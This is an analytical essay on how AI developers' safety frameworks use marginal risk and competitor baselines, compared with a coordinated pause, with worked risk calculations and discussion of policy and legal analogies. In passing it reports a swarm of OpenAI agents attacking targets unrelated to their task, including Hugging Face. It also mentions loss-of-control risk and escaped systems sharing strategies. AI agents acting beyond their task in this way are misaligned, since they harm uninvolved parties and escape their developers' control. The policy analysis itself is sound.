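Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to study how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

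| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

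A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to each new model. But Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

All these figures measure time, so converting them into added risk requires another assumption. If each extra month before dangerous capabilities arrived lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, a delay of two and a half days would lower it by less than 0.02 points. The benefit could be zero if nobody used the time to improve safety, and the risk could rise if the delay gave a less careful company the lead.

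The estimate is also weak evidence about releases, because it concerns delays to training runs, which change when a model exists. Releasing a finished model lets rivals distill it and shows investors what it can earn, so withholding one could slow rivals by more than the estimated two or three days.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A developer that expects its rivals to be reckless will calculate a lower added risk for its own system. Koessler and colleagues worried that this could encourage recklessness. Suppose two developers each have a limit on added risk of 1 percentage point, and the risk of catastrophe is 3.0% if both hold back, 5.5% if one releases its system and 6.0% if both do. If each expects the other to release, each calculates an added risk of only 0.5 points, so both can release within the limit even though together they raise the risk from 3.0% to 6.0%.

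| What the developer expects its rival to do | Risk if it withholds | Risk if it releases | Added risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5.5% | 6.0% | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Hold back | 3.0% | 5.5% | 2.5 points | No |

If each developer expects the other to release, both pass the test and release their systems. If each expects the other to hold back, both fail the test and hold back. In either case, both developers have forecast correctly and obeyed the limit, yet the two outcomes differ by 3.0 points of risk.

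When both release, their reported increases add up to only 1.0 point, although together they raised the risk by 3.0 points. This can happen without either of them lying, but commercial pressure favors the more pessimistic forecast because it is the one that permits a release.

A regulator could ask developers to publish their forecasts of rivals' releases and later compare them with the actual release dates. This would expose a developer that kept predicting rival systems that never appeared. It would be much less useful where a developer's own release leads rivals to release sooner. The rivals' systems would then arrive on schedule and the forecast would look accurate, even if those systems would have come much later had the developer held back.

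## Comparing with a competitor's system

Using a competitor's system as the baseline takes less guesswork than forecasting everything rivals will do, because the comparison is with one known system that is already on the market or about to arrive.

Suppose two equally capable AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon. One developer blocks nearly all requests for such help, and its rival blocks very few. Attackers can use the rival's system instead, so the first developer's filters prevent few attacks. The filters still cost money, and they sometimes block legitimate biologists, who may switch to the rival and give the less careful company more revenue and influence.

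In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's chief executive also sees a benefit in leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices work and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

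The two arguments require different evidence. The first is that weaker safeguards add little risk if attackers would otherwise use a rival's system. The second is that a careful company does more good by staying ahead, and this benefit could justify a release that does add risk. Amodei's evidence for the benefit comes largely from his own experience of hiring, and his company profits from the conclusion.

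### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a system at the High level, and it must have them during development for one at the Critical level. It may relax these requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, under the following conditions:

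- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It may adjust its safeguards only in the capability area concerned.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI also considers other companies' systems in its ordinary release decisions. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards for a release are good enough, and the baseline risk from those systems is one factor it considers. OpenAI did not attach the five conditions to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release even if OpenAI never used the clause.

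OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, after a model called Astra came close to that level in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first Critical model. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, so the new version had apparently not yet replaced the clause.

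### Anthropic's changing exception

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with government authorities. The policy gave the example of a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened, when AI would help with the defense.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, and kept the wider form in its May 2025 version. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that the increase in risk attributable to it "would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government for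 regulation. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the other developer.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to begin with strong requirements for future systems and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, it begins with weaker requirements and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it turned one requirement for more advanced systems, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

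The reversal also shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic used to need grounds for thinking a rival's safeguards were inadequate before it could relax its own, but now it needs good evidence about its rivals before it has to do more. That evidence is likely to be missing often, and the weaker requirement then applies, whereas the old rule would have kept the stricter one in force. The current commitments about competitors are as follows.

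| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one ("clear evidence") | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have, or will soon have, such models can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained ("strong evidence") | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if needed |
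| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost ("strong evidence") | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic stated in a November 2026 filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. But METR, an outside evaluator, thought it plausible that models from July already had (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The commitments to delay may therefore soon become relevant. But the commitment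 that applies to a leading company will rarely bind if several companies are close together, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that none of them will soon catch up.

### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Version 3.4 also sets requirements for when Anthropic uses its competitors to justify its own decisions. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because Anthropic may have sped up the development of some of those systems, so their risks may not all be unavoidable.

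Suppose Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly on the strength of a marginal risk analysis. It must then address four further subjects in its risk report:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- any benefits of keeping its models available or developing more advanced ones
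- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy ordinarily make the final decision. If the analysis plays a major role in that decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total.

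These rules make it harder for Anthropic to rely quietly on a rival's conduct, but they don't limit how much risk it may accept on that basis. A board could use the same reasoning to approve a release with an absolute risk of 6% or 16%, provided the competitor's system was about as dangerous.

### Four other companies and the European code

Other companies make the comparison in looser terms. Williams and colleagues described these policies as they stood in October 2025:

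- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it may still relax security for a model whose capabilities are no different from those of public models with weaker security.
- Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches its critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model.
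- Microsoft's comparison with available tools includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- Amazon's comparison may also cover other companies' models, though its framework says little about them.

None of the five interchangeable systems in the earlier example would count as critical under a literal reading of Meta's test, because attackers without access to one could use another instead. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

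The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates security measures, such as those against model theft, from safety measures. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let companies judge security risks against open models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks. There is good reason to treat the two differently, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than a free download, while removing the filters from a service with millions of users could cause harm even if its model is no better than the free one.

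### What a company has to know about its rival

Williams and colleagues say that to lower its safeguards without raising the total risk, a company has to establish that a rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. The companies' frameworks don't explain how they would establish these things.

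Companies can find it hard to judge the capability of even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, use different methods, or exaggerate performance. If it overestimates the rival's capability, it may relax its own safeguards without good reason. Joint evaluations, which some companies have tried, could help.

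Safeguards are even less visible, because rivals keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons and a model's answers may not reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection in different ways. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to measure anyone else's reliably.

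Overestimating a rival's capability and overlooking its safeguards both make it look more dangerous than it is, which gives a company that wants lower costs a reason to relax. The uncertainties also compound. If a company were 80% sure of each of the three findings, and they were independent, it would be only 51% sure of all of them. (Those percentages are invented, as are the others in this section unless attributed to a named source.)

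### Whether attackers would switch

Even if a company knew everything about its rival, it could be wrong about the effect on misuse. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two conditions questionable. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, so an attacker might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted service to a downloadable model can require better hardware and more skill. They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

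Suppose misuse would create 2.0 percentage points of catastrophe risk if every attacker could get help from an AI system, and that the risk is proportional to the share of attackers who get help. A company with strong safeguards runs the best-known system, which every attacker would try first. If 80% of attackers know about a less protected rival and 90% of those would switch to it, 72% still get help and the risk is 1.44 points. Dropping the company's safeguards would raise the risk to 2.0 points, an increase of 0.56. If access to both systems also made attackers more effective and raised the total to 2.5 points, the increase would be 1.06. If the company had assumed that every attacker would switch to the rival and that none would combine the two systems, it would have estimated the increase as zero.

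### Accidents and loss of control

The number of accidents depends on how many people use poorly protected systems. Williams and colleagues mention harmful health advice, help with suicide, and worsening mental health as examples. If a company with 100 million users lowers its safeguards to a rival's level, it exposes all of those users to greater risk. The rival's users already faced that risk, but this does not offset the increase. Most accidents of this kind are far from catastrophic, but wider use could also make a severe one more likely.

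Loss of control is a still worse fit for the competitor baseline. In an illustration from Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and a second such model could double that. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* systems causes one is:

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

This gives 1.99% for two systems and about 9.6% for ten. The competitor baseline leaves out this increase because it replaces one system with another, when in reality both would be running.

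The total would be lower if the systems tended to fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a training method that all the developers use. It could be higher if the systems made each other more dangerous. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control.

### OpenAI's test against open-weight models

A company can test open-weight rivals directly because it can download them. OpenAI did so before it released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. OpenAI altered gpt-oss to estimate the most help a skilled attacker could get from it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the results with those of existing open-weight models and o3, OpenAI's closed model.

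The altered version performed worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's High level in both areas. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model nearly matched the altered version. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

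OpenAI did not need its competitor clause, because even the altered model did not reach High. Its comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because it compared its own model's worst case with the ordinary performance of the others. Altering the other models too would probably have narrowed any gap.

But the study measured only capability, and attackers who had never tried the alternatives could still use a model from a well-known American company. Nobody can recall the model now that people have downloaded it. The next developer to make this comparison can count gpt-oss among the existing models, so this baseline also changes over time.

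### Following the least careful company

If companies may match the weakest safeguards in the industry, the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues warn that a single company abandoning safety norms could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once. The decline could also be gradual, as in the 20-release example. OpenAI promises not to increase risk "meaningfully" and Anthropic used to speak of a "small" increase, but neither defined its term with a number.

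OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent such a race, but it's weak by itself. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 60%, OpenAI could fall to 61% and still be more protective, although the share getting through would rise from 1% to 39%. Only the condition on overall risk could rule that out, and it is the hardest condition to verify.

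Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his personal view. He points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though he grants that people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic suddenly changed its principles, but it doesn't address the worry about a race.

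Williams and Freund give a better defense. If Anthropic had kept both its commitment to pause and the exception for competitors, it would have had a motive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. They still fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

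They also welcome Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards as support for a race to the top. That promise covers only improvements that Anthropic could make at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's, and it doesn't require a delay. The temptation to follow a careless rival is strongest when safeguards are expensive or slow to build.

A leading company can sometimes hold back a release without waiting for its rivals. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its policy did not need to require the pause, because Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate. Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

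The law may also discourage companies from weakening their safeguards because competitors have. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. An AI company that adopted a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

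### Railways and coal mines

The European railway rule GAMAB also compares a new system with existing ones, but its baseline is the state of the art, whereas the competitor clauses for AI let a company move toward the least protected system available. The word "globally" in GAMAB's name lets a designer accept more risk in one part of the system and make up for it in another, but an operator can't use the most dangerous railway in Europe as the baseline for a new one.

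Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They find similar reasoning in biological research, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already have it. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, work under strict regulatory oversight.

US courts have examined the claim that someone else would cause the same harm anyway. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved four leases that would extend two large coal mines in Wyoming. It said that refusing them would make no appreciable difference to national carbon emissions, because other mines would supply the coal. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected this reasoning because BLM lacked adequate evidence that other mines would replace all the coal. The court also found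 that the assumption contradicted basic economics, since a smaller supply raises the price of coal and some power plants then burn less. It told BLM to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases.

Another appeals court had reached a similar view in *Mid States Coalition for Progress v. Surface Transportation Board* (2003), a case about a new railway line that would carry cheaper coal. The court called it illogical to suppose that demand for coal would stay the same when coal became cheaper and easier to get. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on environmental reviews, which weakens these cases as precedents, but the economic point still holds.

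For AI, the corresponding figure is the share of a system's risk that a rival would replace:

added risk = risk from the system alone × (1 − share replaced)

If the system alone would create 2.0 points of risk, the added risk is zero when a competitor's system would replace all of that risk, 0.2 points when it would replace 90%, and 0.8 points when it would replace 60%. In the earlier example with attackers who switch, the share replaced is 72%. The formula suits misuse better than loss of control, where a competitor's system may replace none of the risk.

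Replacement could be more complete for software than for coal. A mine needs workers and machinery to produce each extra ton, while people can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost, so its price need not rise when another system disappears. Hosted systems are more like coal because they depend on scarce computing power, so a rival may have to raise prices or turn customers away. A company that cites a competitor's system should therefore estimate the share replaced separately for each kind of rival and harm, and publish its evidence.

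## Comparing with a coordinated pause

In the example of five companies with interchangeable systems, each company could truthfully report that it added no risk, although the five together added 3 points. The strongest argument for the coordinated-pause baseline is that no other baseline shows how much risk the developers could avoid by holding back together.

The argument is strongest for governments. Unlike a company, a government can stop every developer in its territory, and several governments acting together can stop more. For them, a joint pause is what would happen if they chose differently.

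### Risk that nobody reports

One critic of marginal risk reasoned that, with three to ten developers at the frontier, a single developer's added risk should be a tenth to a third of the total. The critic argued that dividing the risk of human extinction by three or ten is unlikely to make an unacceptable risk acceptable. A reader replied with an example in which the fraction is far smaller, and the critic accepted the correction.

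In the example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone. Whichever gets there first settles the outcome. There is a 10% chance that its system is safe and stops dangerous ones from arising later, and a 90% chance that it causes a catastrophe. With *n* developers, the risk is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>)

(These percentages are invented, as are the others in this section unless attributed to a named source.)

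| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Total risk | Increase from the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The three developers are identical, so each can present itself as the last one in the table. Each then reports an added risk of 2.88 points given the other two, which is about 3% of the total. Their reports add up to 8.64 points, and none of them includes the remaining 80.64. A comparison with a pause by all three has a baseline risk of zero, so it counts all 89.28 points.

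The amount of risk left out of the three reports depends on the size of the risk. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building the dangerous system, the total risk would be 2.67%. Each developer would add 0.88 percentage points, so the reports together would leave out 0.03 points. The critic's division by the number of developers works well in that case because two developers are unlikely to both succeed.

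The amount of risk missing from the sum also depends on how likely the developers are to succeed together. They all use similar technology, so if one succeeds, the others may too. In the extreme case, 80% is the chance that a shared technique works for everyone, and the total risk is 72% whether there are one, two or three developers. When there are several, removing any one of them leaves the total unchanged, so each adds nothing and the sum of their added risks misses all 72 points. Competition has the opposite effect, because a new rival may push the others to take more risks, and that extra risk counts as part of what the rival adds.

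By the same arithmetic, a partial pause reduces risk much less than a full one. If two of the three developers stop and the third carries on, the risk falls only from 89.28% to 72%. About four-fifths of the benefit of a full pause comes when the last developer stops, so an agreement that leaves out one capable company or country could achieve very little.

### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

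The critic also makes a moral objection, using an analogy with biological research. A laboratory does dangerous work with poor security and has a 1% chance each month of starting a global pandemic. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Nobody would think this made their own conduct acceptable.

The analogy is persuasive about blame, but it doesn't show that subtracting the baseline risk is a mistake. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic and two have a 21.4% chance, so the first laboratory adds about 10 points even with the second one running. It would therefore fail an added-risk test too. The test doesn't work when the risks overlap heavily, as in the example with three developers, and there the case against a developer has to rest on the moral objection alone.

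The critic says "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for endangering everyone's lives. The critic also says this reasoning discourages cooperation, because if every company treats its rivals' systems as given and regulators accept this, nobody has to ask whether the companies could stop together. This objection applies to the rule more than to any company that follows it.

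One commenter answered that developers build advanced AI because they think their participation improves the odds of a good future, and that nobody justifies it by saying their marginal risk is small. The critic replied that the criticism was aimed at how institutions use marginal risk, whatever individuals believe. Both descriptions fit, since the competitor clauses in company frameworks make the comparison part of formal policy, while Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders thought the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

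A careful company that claims to make the world safer by joining the race is claiming negative added risk, and comparing with a pause is a harder test of that claim. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 7% in a race without the company, 6% in a race with it, and 3% if everyone pauses. The company can truthfully say that it lowers the risk by one percentage point, but it is also taking part in a race that leaves the risk three points higher than a pause would.

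The critic also objects that under the companies' method, a developer can shrink the added risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. A limit on the increase per month would prevent this for one developer. But if ten developers were each allowed to add one point a month, the total could still rise by ten points a month.

### Dividing the risk among several causes

The simplest division gives each of the three developers an equal share of the 89.28%, or 29.76 percentage points. The shares add up to the full amount, and the division is fair as long as the developers are alike.

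A more general method is to suppose that the developers arrive one at a time, calculate how much each adds on arrival, and average that amount over every possible order. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. In the example, each developer is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, so its share is the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88, which is again 29.76.

The method also works when developers differ. Suppose one developer has an 80% chance of building the dangerous system and another has a 20% chance, and the chance of catastrophe once someone builds it is still 90%. Alone, the first developer creates a risk of 72% and the second 18%. Together they create a risk of 75.6%. The first therefore adds 57.6 points to the second's risk, and the second adds 3.6 to the first's. If each reports only what it adds, 14.4 points go unreported. Averaging each developer's risk alone with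 the risk it adds gives 64.8 points for the first and 10.8 for the second, which add up to 75.6.

Some courts would apply a stricter rule to the asbestos case from Williams and colleagues, holding all five mining companies liable for the worker's cancer. If the liability is joint, the worker can demand full compensation from any one company, but can collect it only once.

| Way of assigning the risk | Each of three developers | Sum |
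|---|---|---|
| Added risk, given the other two | 2.88 points | 8.64 points |
| Equal split | 29.76 points | 89.28 points |
| Each answers for the whole | 89.28 points | 267.84 points |

Full responsibility is meant to prevent a group of companies from escaping liability by blaming each other, but it counts the same risk three times, so the last row can't serve as a measurement. Amodei prefers another rule, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies would pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, responsibility would be divided according to fault, and complying with AI legislation wouldn't shield them. A careful company would then owe less than a careless one, even if both had built equally dangerous systems. But liability is worthless after an extinction, and Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that it can't ensure safety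 by itself.

None of these shares measures how much one developer's decision would change the risk. If one of the three withdraws, the risk falls by 2.88 points, whatever share of the blame it was assigned. A regulator could still use the equal split to divide a limited risk allowance among the developers.

### If every developer acted alike

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* includes a measure between added risk and a comparison with a pause. For each type of threat, Anthropic set out to assess both its own marginal risk and what it calls "absolute" risk, which is the risk across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. The name is confusing because absolute risk usually refers to the risk in the world with rivals as they are.

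Suppose a careful developer's system has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and two careless rivals' systems each have a 3% chance. If the events are independent, the figures are as follows.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Added risk of the careful developer, given its rivals | 0.94 points |
| Risk if all three acted like the careful developer | 2.97% |
| Risk if all three acted like one of its rivals | 8.73% |
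| Risk with the three as they are | 6.85% |
| Risk if all three refrained from building such systems | 0% |

A developer can't improve its result on the all-alike measure by pointing to worse rivals, because the calculation doesn't include their conduct. The measure shows whether the developer's practices would be safe if everyone adopted them. In the example with three identical developers, each would have to report 89.28% instead of 2.88 points.

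But in the imagined world, every developer continues, with the same models and safeguards as the reporting company. The result therefore doesn't measure how much risk a pause would avoid. For a careful company, it can also be far below the risk people actually face, as the gap between 2.97% and 6.85% shows.

Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible" on both measures. The same verbal rating can cover very different levels of risk. The careful developer's 0.94 points and 2.97% could easily receive the same rating, although the second figure is about three times the first.

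Mowshowitz writes that the August 2026 report also covers both absolute and marginal risk. It is unclear from his summary whether Anthropic still defines absolute risk by imagining that every developer acts as it does. He also reports a change in the result for misalignment, meaning AI systems acting in ways their developers would reject. Anthropic thought its individual findings supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

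### A pause that might collapse

The main objection to the coordinated-pause baseline is that the pause may never happen, or may fail. If a developer holds back expecting its rivals to join, they could use the time to overtake it. The risk might then be higher than if the developer had released its system.

An analyst can include this possibility by weighting the two outcomes. Suppose the risk over ten years is 3.0% if the pause holds, 6.5% if it collapses, and 6.0% if the developer releases its system now. If *p* is the chance that the pause holds, then:

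baseline risk = 3.0*p* + 6.5(1 − *p*) = 6.5 − 3.5*p*

added risk = 6.0 − (6.5 − 3.5*p*) = 3.5*p* − 0.5

| Chance that the pause holds | Baseline risk | Added risk of release | Within a 1-point limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5% | −0.5 points | Yes |
| 14% | 6.0% | 0 points | Yes |
| 30% | 5.45% | 0.55 points | Yes |
| 43% | 5.0% | 1.0 point | Borderline |
| 70% | 4.05% | 1.95 points | No |
| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0 points | No |

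Trying to pause is safer than releasing if the pause has more than about a 14% chance of holding, but the release exceeds the limit only if that chance is above about 43%. Between the two figures, the rule permits a release even though trying to pause would leave less risk, because the limit allows up to one percentage point of added risk.

These thresholds depend on how bad a collapse would be. If secret projects and a final sprint raised the risk after a collapse to 8.0%, a pause would need a 40% chance of holding to be safer than release, and release would exceed the limit only if that chance were above 60%. Supporters of a pause therefore also have to plan for its failure.

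The chance that a pause holds also depends on what the participants want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to go ahead whatever the others do, so a pause needs enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the others do, so a pause mainly needs reliable evidence that they are. The critic suggests that AI could be a stag hunt if a single project is very likely to kill everyone, since its developers would have little reason to go first.

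A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives illustrative figures. If a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is about 80% when it builds the technology quickly but only 60% when someone else does, stopping alone looks worse to it than continuing. The company would favor a joint pause if the pause brought the chance of disaster well below the 20% it expects from building quickly.

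Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the chance of disaster very low, possibly below 1%, if his own company reaches superintelligence first. A company with that much confidence in itself has little safety reason to wait, even if everyone else does, and this could break an agreement to pause. If several companies were each this confident, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, and at least some of them would be badly wrong about their own systems.

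Developers' forecasts of a pause can be self-fulfilling, just as their forecasts of rivals' releases can. An outside body should therefore estimate *p*, and also how *p* would change if all the leading companies announced that they would join the pause.

### The costs of holding back

Even a pause that everyone obeys could carry risks. Amodei rejects one because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are very large, and he thinks careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

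A pause could let authoritarian states get ahead only if they stay out of the agreement or break it. In that case, the analyst should describe the result as a partial pause and give it a higher risk than 3.0%. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That supports some delay by American companies, but not an indefinite one.

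The benefits lost to a pause count toward catastrophe risk only if they would have prevented catastrophes, so the 3.0% for a successful pause has to include the risk of any pandemics that AI would have averted. Cures for ordinary diseases, which are central to Bostrom's argument against long delays, have to be weighed separately.

A pause might also achieve little if researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks this was true in 2023, when many people called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are very informative, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

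The timing of a pause and how it is used are part of the baseline. If researchers do nothing with a two-year pause, it may only delay the same danger by two years. That would still lower the risk measured over a ten-year period, because part of the danger would fall outside the period. To measure a lasting improvement, an analyst should therefore also compare the risk after development resumes with the risk in a world without the pause, starting both periods at the same level of capability.

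If companies keep buying computer chips during the pause, they may be able to train much larger systems as soon as it ends, with less time to study the systems in between. Negotiators could limit the stock of chips as well as their use, but this would make the agreement more costly and harder to reach.

### Proposals to stop or slow down together

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train AI systems. Because the parties don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

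Amodei proposed something weaker in September 2026. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want companies to halt training or technical progress. He gives two reasons for the change: AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents recently attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

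His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Companies give embedded evaluators from outside organizations the kind of access that employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
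- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A slower race is a different baseline from a pause, and it can be the better option if it is more likely to last. Suppose an agreement to slow down would bring the risk to 4.5% if it held, a full pause would bring it to 3.0% if it held, and either would leave it at 6.5% if it failed. An agreement to slow down with an 80% chance of holding gives an expected risk of 4.9%, while a full pause with a 40% chance gives 5.1%. The pause becomes the better option if its chance of holding rises above about 46%.

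By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar measures industry-wide, and that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also outlined legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. These measures make coordination easier, but a hotline doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

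Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining shows why verification matters. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought that an employee would expose such a deception. Embedded evaluators could answer the question directly if they could see the training schedule from before the announcement and were free to publish what they found.

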